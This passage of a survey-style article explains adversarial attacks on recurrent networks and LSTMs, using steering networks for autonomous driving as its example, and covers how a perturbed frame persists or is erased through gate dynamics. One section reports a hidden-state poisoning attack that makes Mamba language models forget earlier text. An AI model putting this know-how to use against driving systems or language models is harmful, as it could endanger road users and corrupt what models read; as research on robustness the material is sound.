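# Adversarial Attacks on Critical Time Steps in Recurrent Networks and LSTMs, and What They Mean for Autonomous Driving

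## Recurrent networks, their memory and adversarial perturbations

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as words, sensor readings or video frames, one step at a time and passes an internal state from each step to the next. This state serves as a memory, so the output at one step can depend on much earlier inputs. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the best-known kind of RNN, has learned gates that control what the memory keeps, adds and outputs.

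An adversarial attack makes a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. If the model handles each image separately, the change affects only the output for that image. In a recurrent network, it may also affect later outputs, because the altered input changes the memory used to produce them. This matters for self-driving cars, whose software receives images of the road as a stream of frames and often carries information from one frame to the next.

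### How an RNN and an LSTM remember

A plain RNN holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it at each time step $t$ from the new input $x_t$ and the previous state. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give the update and the output $y_t$ as

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t + b_y$$

$W$, $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and the $b$ terms are offsets. Training sets them once, and the network uses the same values at every step. The tanh function squeezes each entry into the range −1 to 1. Every step multiplies the whole state by $W$ and mixes in the new input, so nothing protects old information.

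Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in the 1990s to hold information for longer. It adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
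c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate scales each entry of the old cell state, keeping nearly all of it when the gate is near 1 and almost none when it is near 0. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, which holds the new information, enters the cell state. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the output layer and the next step's gates receive.

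Suppose one entry of the cell state stands at 0.8, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −1. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, so most of the old value survives and the new frame barely registers. But the network computes all three gates afresh at every step, partly from the current input. A frame therefore affects both what enters the memory and how much of the old memory outlasts it. (The original LSTM had no forget gate at all. Felix Gers and colleagues added it in 2000.)

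The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, is simpler than the LSTM. It has no separate cell state. Its new hidden state is a weighted average of the previous state and a candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, so a single update gate $z_t$ replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. A reset gate controls how much of the previous state goes into the candidate.

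### Gradients through time

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradients can be computed for an RNN by unrolling its loop into one copy of the network for each time step. The copies share the same weights, and each passes its hidden state to the next. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) that, for a sequence of fixed length, the unrolled network is equivalent to an ordinary feed-forward network in which each time step is a layer.

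Training runs the chain rule backwards through this unrolled network, from the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) to the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and carries the same calculation on to the input. If the total loss $L$ is the sum of a loss $L_t$ at each step, its gradient with respect to the input at step $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} \left( \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{s+1}}{\partial h_s} \right) \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}$$

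A small change to $x_s$ alters $h_s$, which alters $h_{s+1}$, and so on up to step $t$. The sum adds up the effects on every output from step $s$ onwards. For a frame at step 3 and an output at step 10, the bracket contains seven factors. For an LSTM, $h$ stands for the hidden state and the cell state together. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used unrolling for the first attack on an LSTM and arranged these sensitivities in a matrix with one entry for each pair of input step and output step.

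### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. Even models that do well on ordinary data can be fooled this way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a weighted sum. If each of $n$ input values shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 50,000 input values, an average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the sum grows by 3.5, though each value moves by less than one per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues extend the explanation to LSTMs, which they count among the architectures designed to behave in a nearly linear way so that they are easier to train.

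Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only its sign, and move every input value by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct answer. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this was enough to change how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph.

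Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. After each step of size $\alpha$ it moves the result back to the nearest point that the rules of the attack allow:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

The index $k$ counts rounds of the attack, not time steps. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection back into it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. PGD has been a standard test since, although their evidence comes from small still images.

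The set $S$ is the perturbation budget. For a single image, it usually caps how much any pixel may change. A sequence also needs a limit on how many time steps the attacker may alter, and Papernot and colleagues already suggested counting the altered steps as a measure of size. Timing matters because of this second limit, since an attacker who may alter only two frames in a hundred, rather than all of them, must choose which two.

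### Access and occasion

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradients above exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs. The attacker must then estimate gradients from many queries, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong, but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Likewise, a successful white-box attack on a driving model demonstrates a weakness in the network, but is much weaker evidence about who could exploit it.

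The other division is by when the attack takes place. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model itself during training, while evasion attacks change only the inputs to a finished model at run time. Perturbing chosen frames of a trained network's input video is therefore evasion. NIST also separates video attacks into sparse ones, which alter a few frames, and dense ones, which alter all of them.

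### Where a driving system keeps its past

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of separate parts. Perception uses cameras and other sensors to detect lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards "end-to-end" systems, which learn all the steps from sensor data to driving plan together. Most of these systems still contain recognisable stages, but training tunes them jointly for the final plan.

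A driving system can use memory at nearly every stage. In perception, many current systems convert camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map-like grid of the surroundings seen from above. *PredMapNet* (2026) distinguishes two ways to add past information to this grid. Stacking feeds in a fixed number of recent frames each time, so a frame stops having any influence once it is too old to be included. Streaming processes frames in order and passes a memory forward, which uses fewer computing resources and retains information from further back. *BEVCast* (2026) streams over three keyframes, and at each one it reads the memory from the previous keyframe and writes a memory for the next. It passes memory forward as an LSTM does, but uses attention instead of gates.

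Later stages also have memories. The research system in *RCT-AD* (Dey, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has three: a bank of past bird's-eye-view features, a running state for each tracked object, and a single-layer LSTM in the trajectory planner. Dey and colleagues added a reliability check in front of the bank because frames spoiled by blur, glare or occlusion could otherwise spread errors through the memory to everything downstream. They were concerned with bad weather and other accidental faults rather than attacks, but an attacker would use the same route. A planner may also remember its own decisions. *Not All History Helps* (2026) points out that when planners feed each plan into the next planning cycle, the old plan can be out of date just when the car brakes, stops or pulls away again.

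### The running example: a network that steers from video

A full driving system is too complex a starting point for studying adversarial perturbations in recurrent networks. A simpler case is a network that uses an LSTM to predict a steering angle from camera images. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) argued for such a design on the grounds that driving is a stateful process, while most steering networks at the time processed each frame independently.

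Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, built the network used as the example from here on. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual kind of network for images, turns each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers. Two LSTM layers of 500 units each then take the lists from a window covering the last five seconds of driving and produce one steering angle. The window slides forward one frame at a time. At two frames per second it holds about ten frames, so a single bad frame is part of the input for about ten successive steering decisions before it leaves the window.

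They trained and tested the network on 7.26 hours of recorded driving from comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot. In their best configuration, adding the LSTM cut the typical steering-wheel error from 17.4 to 14.9 degrees. (The 35% improvement in the abstract is relative to a much smaller CNN.) The LSTM had a larger effect on smoothness. Their measure of how sharply the predicted angle jumps from moment to moment fell from 43.9 to 8.2, as one would expect if each decision depends on several seconds of video.

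It is unclear how much that memory helps with driving. *Human-like working memory signatures emerge from intrinsically plastic artificial neurons* (2025) compared ResNet18, a CNN, with and without an LSTM on steering prediction, and the LSTM improved results only marginally. So the CNN-LSTM is useful for studying how errors move through memory, but it is a poor guide to the models that current cars run.

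In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked CNNs that predict steering from one image at a time. Their white-box attack raised the squared error more than twentyfold on 10 of the 100 test images, and 69-fold in the worst case. In one example, it changed the predicted angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. Unlike recurrent networks, these CNNs have no memory, so perturbing one frame does not affect the prediction for the next.

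### Open loop and closed loop

None of these steering experiments used the network's output to move a vehicle. Eraqi and colleagues compared predicted angles with the human driver's recorded angles and left simulation to future work. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this kind of testing as open-loop, meaning that the scenarios are fixed and the model's actions do not affect what happens next. If the network predicts a turn off the road, the next frame still shows the road as the human driver saw it.

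In a closed loop, the driving model's outputs move the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and so change its later inputs. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes two ways of handling the other traffic. Other vehicles may respond to the car, as in a typical closed-loop test, or they may replay recorded paths while only the car's own view changes. Replay is realistic until the car does something a real driver would have reacted to.

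The two kinds of test can disagree. *CriticalScenes* (2026) observes that a planned path that looks reasonable beside the recording may turn out differently once the car has to replan repeatedly from wherever it has ended up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores on NAVSIM, which rates plans against real recordings, with scores on Bench2Drive, where the planner drives a simulated car. Over the eight methods with complete data, the overall rankings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though some pairs of methods changed places. NAVSIM's collision score alone was a much weaker predictor, at 0.45. The sample is small, but this weaker result matters because collisions are the main concern in an attack on a car.

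An attack can do less or more harm in a closed loop than an open-loop test suggests. In a closed loop, the car can steer back after it drifts, which an open-loop test cannot register. But a car that has left its usual path also encounters views that were rare in its training data, and Guan and colleagues describe how errors then compound. An open-loop attack that shifts a steering angle therefore shows that the output is wrong, but not whether the car would crash.

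The remaining question is whether it matters when in a sequence a perturbation falls. If an attacker can alter one frame of a long drive by a fixed amount, the LSTM might dilute that frame among its neighbours. Eraqi and colleagues expected longer windows to make the steering less sensitive to individual misread frames. But the frame might also arrive when the gates are open to new information, and the LSTM might then retain it, so that the error continues after the frame has passed. If every frame were equally useful to the attacker, a random choice would be enough, and a defender would have no reason to guard one moment more closely than another. Any frames that are much more damaging than others are critical time steps, which both attacker and defender will want to find.

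## How a change at one time step travels through the memory

Suppose an attacker alters the frame at step $s$ and leaves every later frame clean. From step $s+1$ onwards, the attacked network and an untouched copy receive the same inputs and differ only in their memories. The attack's later effect depends on whether that difference shrinks, persists or grows.

### One factor for each step

For a plain RNN, the chain of derivatives in the gradient formula answers this as long as the gap is small. Each step after $s$ contributes a Jacobian $J_k$, a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the old state on each entry of the new one, and the output layer contributes $V$:

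$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} = V \, J_t \, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{s+1} \, \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}, \qquad J_k = \operatorname{diag}(1 - h_k^2)\, W$$

The term $1 - h_k^2$ is the slope of the tanh function. It equals 1 when an entry of the state is 0 and falls towards 0 as the entry approaches 1 or −1. So each factor depends on both the fixed weights and the state, which depends on the images the camera has captured.

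With a single hidden unit, $W$ is a number $w$. If the state stays close to zero, 20 steps with $w = 0.9$ leave 12% of the disturbance. With $w = 1$ nearly all of it remains, and with $w = 1.1$ it grows 6.7 times. But if the state stays at 0.9, the slope is only 0.19, and less than 1% of the disturbance is left after three steps, even with $w = 1.1$.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived the general condition while studying why training gradients vanish or explode. Because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, each step can enlarge a disturbance by at most the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If that factor is below 1, every disturbance dies out at least geometrically. If it is above 1, a disturbance can grow, but not necessarily, because the tanh may still flatten the change.

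Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their proof needs the largest singular value, which is the maximum stretch, and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives it that way. The difference matters for attacks. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so any small disturbance eventually vanishes, but a network like this can still magnify it for several frames first. Near a state of zero, a disturbance of 0.01 in the second entry becomes 0.04 in the first entry one step later. It is still 0.04 after two steps and takes about five steps to return to near its original size.

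Over long sequences, the growth of a disturbance is usually measured by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two states grows. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), nearby states separate when the exponent is positive, converge when it is negative, and do neither quickly when it is near zero. The calculation averages over many steps and several random input sequences, so the exponent describes the network as a whole. Disturbances may still grow at individual steps in a network with a negative exponent.

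A network that has to remember something will often learn to make a change persist without shrinking or growing. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They then approximated each network by a linear one around states where it comes to rest. In that approximation, the effect of an input $x$ after $k$ further steps is $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$, where $J^{\text{inp}}$ turns the input into a change of state and $J^{\text{rec}}$ carries that change forward one step.

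For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, one direction in the state had an eigenvalue close to 1 and held information for around 1,000 words. The next two held it for around 100 words, and most of the rest faded fast. The network used the longest-lasting direction to keep a running tally of sentiment.

The timing of a disturbance hardly matters along such a direction, because the memory keeps the error whenever it arrives. The lasting effect depends on how much of the disturbance points in the slow direction, since the rest soon disappears. Timing becomes important when the factors vary from step to step.

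### The first attack to use this Jacobian

Papernot and colleagues used their matrix of sensitivities, the Jacobian, in two experiments. In one, they trained a small plain RNN on 100 synthetic pairs of ten-step sequences, in which outputs depended strongly on inputs one or two steps earlier. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, they made large changes only at input steps 4 and 6, which they chose because the Jacobian showed a strong effect on the target outputs and a weak effect on the others. This clearly shows propagation, but they gave only one example and left measurement to later work.

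In their better-known result, they made an LSTM that classified film reviews misclassify all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review. The reviews averaged 71.06 words. The LSTM labeled one short complaint about a rental film as positive after they replaced its first word with "Excellent".

This is weaker evidence about memory than it looks. The classifier averaged the LSTM's outputs over all the words, so each replacement affected the average directly through the output at its own position, as well as through the state. The network had also overfitted, with 100% accuracy on the training reviews and 78.21% on the test reviews. The algorithm picked a word without ranking the words by influence, used the Jacobian to choose a replacement, and repeated this until the label changed. Changing 9.18 words, about 13% of the total, was therefore enough to change the label,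 but fewer might have been enough if the words had been well chosen.

### The direct path through an LSTM

In an LSTM, a disturbance can stay in the cell state without passing through a weight matrix. If the gates and the candidate stay as they were, the update multiplies a change in the old cell state by the forget gate and nothing else. From step $s$ to step $t$, the direct path keeps the fraction

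$$f_{s+1} \odot f_{s+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_t$$

of the disturbance in each entry. No forget gate exceeds 1, so this path alone can preserve a disturbance but cannot enlarge it.

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive the simplest case, in which the forget gate keeps a constant value $f$. After $n$ steps $f^n$ is left, and the memory shrinks to about 37% of its size every $-1/\ln f$ steps. For a camera running at 20 frames a second, this gives:

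| Forget gate | Left after 1 second | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.33 seconds |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.68 seconds |
| 0.99 | 82% | 3.4 seconds |
| 0.999 | 98% | 35 seconds |

Small differences between gate values near 1 have large effects on the half-life. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres in one half-life if the gate is 0.95, and about 96 metres if it is 0.99.

How long a disturbance lasts also depends on the frame rate and on how the software uses the LSTM. The steering network of Eraqi and colleagues receives two frames a second in a window of about ten frames. With a forget gate of 0.95, about 63% of a disturbance from the oldest frame would remain at the end of the window. The frame then drops out of the window and no longer affects the output. An LSTM that carries its state through the whole drive has no such cut-off.

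Different entries of the cell state also forget at different rates. Mahto and colleagues built a language model in which 80% of the units in one layer had timescales below 20 steps and the rest ranged into the thousands. With such a mix, a disturbance can shrink quickly at first and then persist. If it is split equally between units with a forget gate of 0.5 and units with a forget gate of 0.99, almost all of the first half is gone within a third of a second, but 41% of the original total remains after a second.

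Other work also suggests that the forget gate is the main control on how long an LSTM remembers. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026) summarises that work and applies it. Hirschi took an LSTM that predicts the moisture of wildfire fuels with a ten-hour response time and adapted it to fuels with response times of 1, 100 and 1,000 hours. The method achieved accuracy comparable to that of other methods while changing only a small fraction of the parameters they change.

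Mahto and colleagues, however, get a constant forget gate only by assuming zero input after the initial moment and no influence from the hidden state on the gates. With real video, the gates change at every frame. The fraction of a memory that remains is the product of the gate values, so a single low value can erase most of it. If the gate is 0.95 for 19 frames and 0.05 for one, about 2% remains. Raising the average gate value to the 20th power would give 14%, seven times too much. A false memory is therefore mostly lost if it is planted just before the network clears that entry, but it may last if it is planted just afterwards.

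### The indirect paths through the gates

The cell state also feeds the hidden state, and the hidden state helps to set all the gates at the next step. Writing $\delta$ for a small gap between the attacked and clean runs, after the input is clean again,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta c_k &= f_k \odot \delta c_{k-1} + c_{k-1} \odot \delta f_k + \tilde{c}_k \odot \delta i_k + i_k \odot \delta \tilde{c}_k \\
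\delta h_k &= o_k \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_k) \odot \delta c_k + \tanh(c_k) \odot \delta o_k
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term on the first line is the direct path. The next three are indirect paths, through which the disturbance changes how much old memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and what that information is. The last term on the second line is the path through the output gate, which changes the hidden state at the current step and, through it, the other gates at the next step. $\delta h_{k-1}$ causes all these gate changes through the recurrent weights. For the forget gate, $\delta f_k = f_k \odot (1 - f_k) \odot W_f \, \delta h_{k-1}$.

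A one-unit example shows how much the path through the forget gate can matter. Let the cell state be 1, the forget gate 0.95, the output gate 0.9 and the recurrent weight into the forget gate 4. The direct path multiplies a disturbance by 0.95 at each step. The path through the forget gate adds about 0.07 to this factor, for a total of about 1.02. If these values held for 20 steps and the other paths were negligible, the disturbance would grow to 154% of its original size, compared with 36% through the direct path alone. With a recurrent weight of −4, it would shrink to 7%.

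*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) separates the two kinds of path in the gradients used for training. The terms for the direct path stay bounded over a finite sequence. The terms for the indirect paths are products of the weight matrices, so with large weights they can grow quickly and outweigh those for the direct path. To protect the direct path, which carries long-term information, the method randomly blocks gradients through the hidden state during training. In a task that required the LSTM to reproduce symbols after a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82% accuracy at best, and training with the block reached about 100%. The block applies only to training gradients, so a disturbance can still take the indirect paths when the finished network runs.

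In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can and Krishnamurthy (2020) use a different method, mathematical analysis, and find a similar division of roles among the gates. The forget gate produces directions in which disturbances fade slowly, while the input and output gates control the spectral radius of the Jacobian (the size of its largest eigenvalue). They analysed networks with random weights, so the result describes the architecture before training, but it is still a reason not to judge an LSTM's sensitivity by its forget gates alone.

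### Adding a false value and erasing a true one

So far the disturbance has been something already in the memory. At the attacked step itself, the altered frame can damage the cell state in two ways. With primes for the attacked run,

$$c'_s - c_s = (f'_s - f_s) \odot c_{s-1} + \left(i'_s \odot \tilde{c}'_s - i_s \odot \tilde{c}_s\right)$$

The second term is a false value: the network stores something that the clean frame did not contain. The first term comes from the forget gate. If the attack lowers the gate, the network loses a true value that earlier, clean frames had put there. (It could also raise the gate, so that the network holds on to a value it should have dropped.)

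Because the forget gate uses a sigmoid, a moderate change in its input can erase most of a memory entry in one step. Moving the input from 3 to −3 lowers the gate's value from about 0.95 to about 0.05, so the network keeps about 5% of the entry instead of 95%.

One frame can write only a limited amount of false information. The input gate lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate between −1 and 1, so, as Kanuparthi and colleagues note, what a single step writes can raise or lower an entry by at most 1. But an entry can build up to a much larger value over many steps, and one low forget gate can remove nearly all of it.

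Suppose a memory entry has reached 5, with a forget gate of 0.95 and 0.25 of new information arriving at each step. If the attack turns that 0.25 into −1, the entry falls to about 3.75. The output gate scales $\tanh(c)$, which stays close to 1, so the output barely changes. If the attack instead drops the forget gate to 0.05, the entry falls to about 0.5 and its tanh to less than half. For an entry near zero, changing the new information has the larger effect, because the forget gate has almost nothing to erase.

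The network also recovers differently from the two kinds of damage. After the attack, the forget gates shrink a false value until the memory is right again. They also shrink the gap left by an erasure, but only because the clean network would have been forgetting the same information. Unless a later frame supplies that information again, the attacked network holds about 5% of what the clean network holds at every later step on the direct path. The network will soon store a car ahead again if it is still in view, but it will not recover a speed-limit sign that the vehicle has already passed.

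Moving a gate that far might take only a small change to the image. In the earlier example, the weighted sum over 50,000 inputs would shift by 6 if each input moved by 0.012, or about three of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. This is only a rough indication, because a steering network has a CNN between the pixels and the gates, and one perturbation would have to move many gates together.

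Gradients predict this kind of damage poorly. The sigmoid is nearly flat at an input of 3, so a linear estimate from its slope there predicts that a shift of −6 would lower the gate's value by 0.27. The actual drop is 0.91. An attacker or defender who judges a time step by its gradient alone could therefore overlook a gate that a large shift would close.

The clearest recent evidence of erasure comes from language models. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) studied Mamba, which carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Its update multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the current input, much as an LSTM's forget gate does. They found that certain short inputs keep this factor low for several steps, so the old state decays geometrically and new content overwrites it. In the first layer,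 a six-token input made the state after a full text point in almost the same direction as the state after those six tokens alone (cosine similarity 0.997).

Le Mercier and colleagues then tested whether the models could still answer true-or-false questions about research abstracts that came before the disruptive text. Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, from 0.242 to about 0.09 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SmolLM3, a Transformer of similar size that can look back at earlier text directly, stayed at or very near 1. Mamba was already weak at the task, and several pieces of text are a larger disruption than one video frame. Even so, they observed the mechanism that the LSTM equations predict in a trained model.

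### When the gap keeps growing after the attack ends

The Jacobian product describes small gaps, but a larger gap may move the network into a different pattern of behaviour. Pascanu and colleagues describe this using attractors, the states to which a network tends if left alone. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. A small push across the border between two basins can leave the network in a different lasting state.

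In a single tanh unit with $w = 1.5$ and no input, the effect of a small change depends on the unit's state when the change occurs. If the unit starts at 0.01, it climbs to about 0.86 within 20 steps and stays there, but if it starts at −0.01, it settles at about −0.86. The initial difference of 0.02 grows to 1.72 and does not fade. If the same 0.02 change is applied after the unit has settled at 0.86, it shrinks to 39% of its size after one step and soon disappears. In a network that is receiving video, later frames may also push the state back across the boundary between the two outcomes, or stop it from settling at all.

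Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the whole attack as a problem in control theory. An engineer who steers a machine chooses inputs that bring its state to a desired value. Here the perturbation $\delta$ is the control input, and the attacker uses it to drive the state away from where it should be. (In this subsection, $\delta$ is the perturbation itself.) Let $h_1$ be the state of the clean network, $h_2$ that of the attacked one and $e = h_2 - h_1$ the gap. Approximating the steps by continuous time, Deka and colleagues obtain

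$$\frac{de}{dt} = A(t, e)\, e + B(t, e, \delta)\, \delta$$

The matrix $B$ describes how the perturbation $\delta$ adds to the gap, and $A$ describes how the network changes the gap by itself. When the attack stops, $\delta$ is zero, so only $A$ affects the gap.

To find out whether the gap then grows, they use the matrix measure $\mu$. Applied to $-A$, it gives a guaranteed minimum growth rate:

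$$\|e(t)\| \ge \|e(t_0)\| \exp \int_{t_0}^{t} -\mu(-A)\, ds$$

If $\mu(-A)$ is negative at all times and for all gaps, the two trajectories keep separating with no further interference. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a gap may also grow when it fails. For a plain RNN, it comes down to requiring for every unit $i$ that

$$\frac{1}{1 - \tanh^2(a_i)} + \sum_{j \ne i} |W_{ij}| < W_{ii}$$

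where $a_i$ is the total input to the unit. Each unit must reinforce itself more strongly than all the others influence it, and its tanh must not be too flat.

Deka and colleagues require this condition to hold at every possible state, which is impossible for a tanh network. Its states stay between −1 and 1, so no gap can keep growing exponentially. The single unit above meets the condition near zero, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5, but fails it at 0.86, where the left side is 3.8. The condition is more useful as a test of particular stretches of a sequence, because while it holds, an existing gap widens without any further change to the input.

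They also derive an upper limit on the gap. The recurrent weights affect this limit exponentially, while the input weights affect it only linearly. This matches the Jacobian product, where the input matrix appears once and the recurrent matrix appears at every step.

Their experiments confirm that the attack works, but the perturbations continue through the sequence, so the experiments do not test what happens after the attack stops. A plain RNN that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time fell from 96% accuracy to 61% when each pixel could change by 0.05, and to 30% at 0.1. A GRU that recognised activities from motion sensors was much more vulnerable on some activities than on others, misclassifying every attacked example of sitting and standing but only 21% of those of lying down.

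### Linear memories and the length of the input

In an RNN the Jacobian changes at every step, which makes it hard to generalize about long sequences. State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, use a linear state update, and in the simpler ones the update matrix is the same at every step. The product of Jacobians is then a power of that matrix.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, use this to analyse SpaceTime, a model that forecasts series such as electricity demand. An encoder with matrix $A$ processes the past values, and a decoder with matrix $\bar{A}$ produces the forecasts. With one layer of each and the nonlinear parts removed, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the input, with entries

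$$H_{ij} = \bar{C} M^i g_j, \qquad M = \bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K}, \qquad g_j = \sum_{m=0}^{n} \bar{A}^{\,n-m}\,\bar{B}\, C A^m B$$

$i$ counts forecast steps and $j$ counts input steps, both from 0, and $n$ is the number of input steps after step $j$. The vector $g_j$ is what input step $j$ contributes to the decoder's state by the end of the input. The remaining matrices carry signals into and out of the two states, and $\bar{K}$ feeds the decoder's predictions back into it. The largest forecast error that a perturbation of size 1 can cause equals the largest singular value of $H$.

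Two kinds of instability make this error grow. If $A$ or $\bar{A}$ has a spectral radius above 1, which Anand and Pappas call open-loop instability, the bound on the error can grow exponentially with the length of the input. If $M$ has a spectral radius above 1, the instability is closed-loop, meaning here that it arises when the model takes its own predictions as input, with no vehicle involved, and the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the model forecasts. Their electricity forecaster used 84 hours of input to predict the next 12. At a spectral radius of 1.05, the highest power of the encoder matrix for that input length would contribute a factor of about 57, while the highest power of the closed-loop matrix over the 12 forecasts would contribute a factor of only 1.7.

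In a small experiment on a noisy sine wave, the adversarial error rose steadily with both the input length and the forecast horizon. The link to instability is less convincing. When Anand and Pappas varied the input length, the encoder's spectral radius lay between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable. When they varied the forecast horizon, the closed-loop radius stayed within 0.3% of 1. The experiment supports the claim that longer sequences let an attacker cause larger errors, but it hardly tests the exponential growth.

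Hamelbeck and Schiffer correspondingly conclude that if an RNN keeps amplifying small perturbations, no single limit on its sensitivity can hold for sequences of every length. Enforcing stability is one defence against this, but Pascanu and colleagues point out that if penalties on the recurrent weights make every disturbance die out exponentially, the information the network was meant to remember dies out as well.

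## How long the damage lasts when later frames are clean

In theory, a disturbance can fade, persist or grow once the input is clean again. To see which happens in trained networks, researchers stop the perturbation partway through a sequence and compare the rest of the run with an undisturbed one. With recorded video, the later frames are the same in both runs, so only the network's memory can carry the damage forward. In a closed loop, the network's actions also change its later input. If a robot arm knocks over a cup, its camera images show a spilled cup even after the perturbation stops. This makes closed-loop experiments much harder to interpret.

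### Forty frames of video

The first experiments on video come from Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. They attacked networks that recognise human activities in UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 short clips in 101 classes. A CNN processed each of 40 frames, and an RNN combined the results over time. For each clip $X$ with correct label $y$, they searched for a perturbation $E$ that raised the network's loss $\ell$ while staying small:

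$$\min_E \; \lambda \|E\|_{2,1} - \ell\left(y, J(X+E)\right), \qquad \|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2$$

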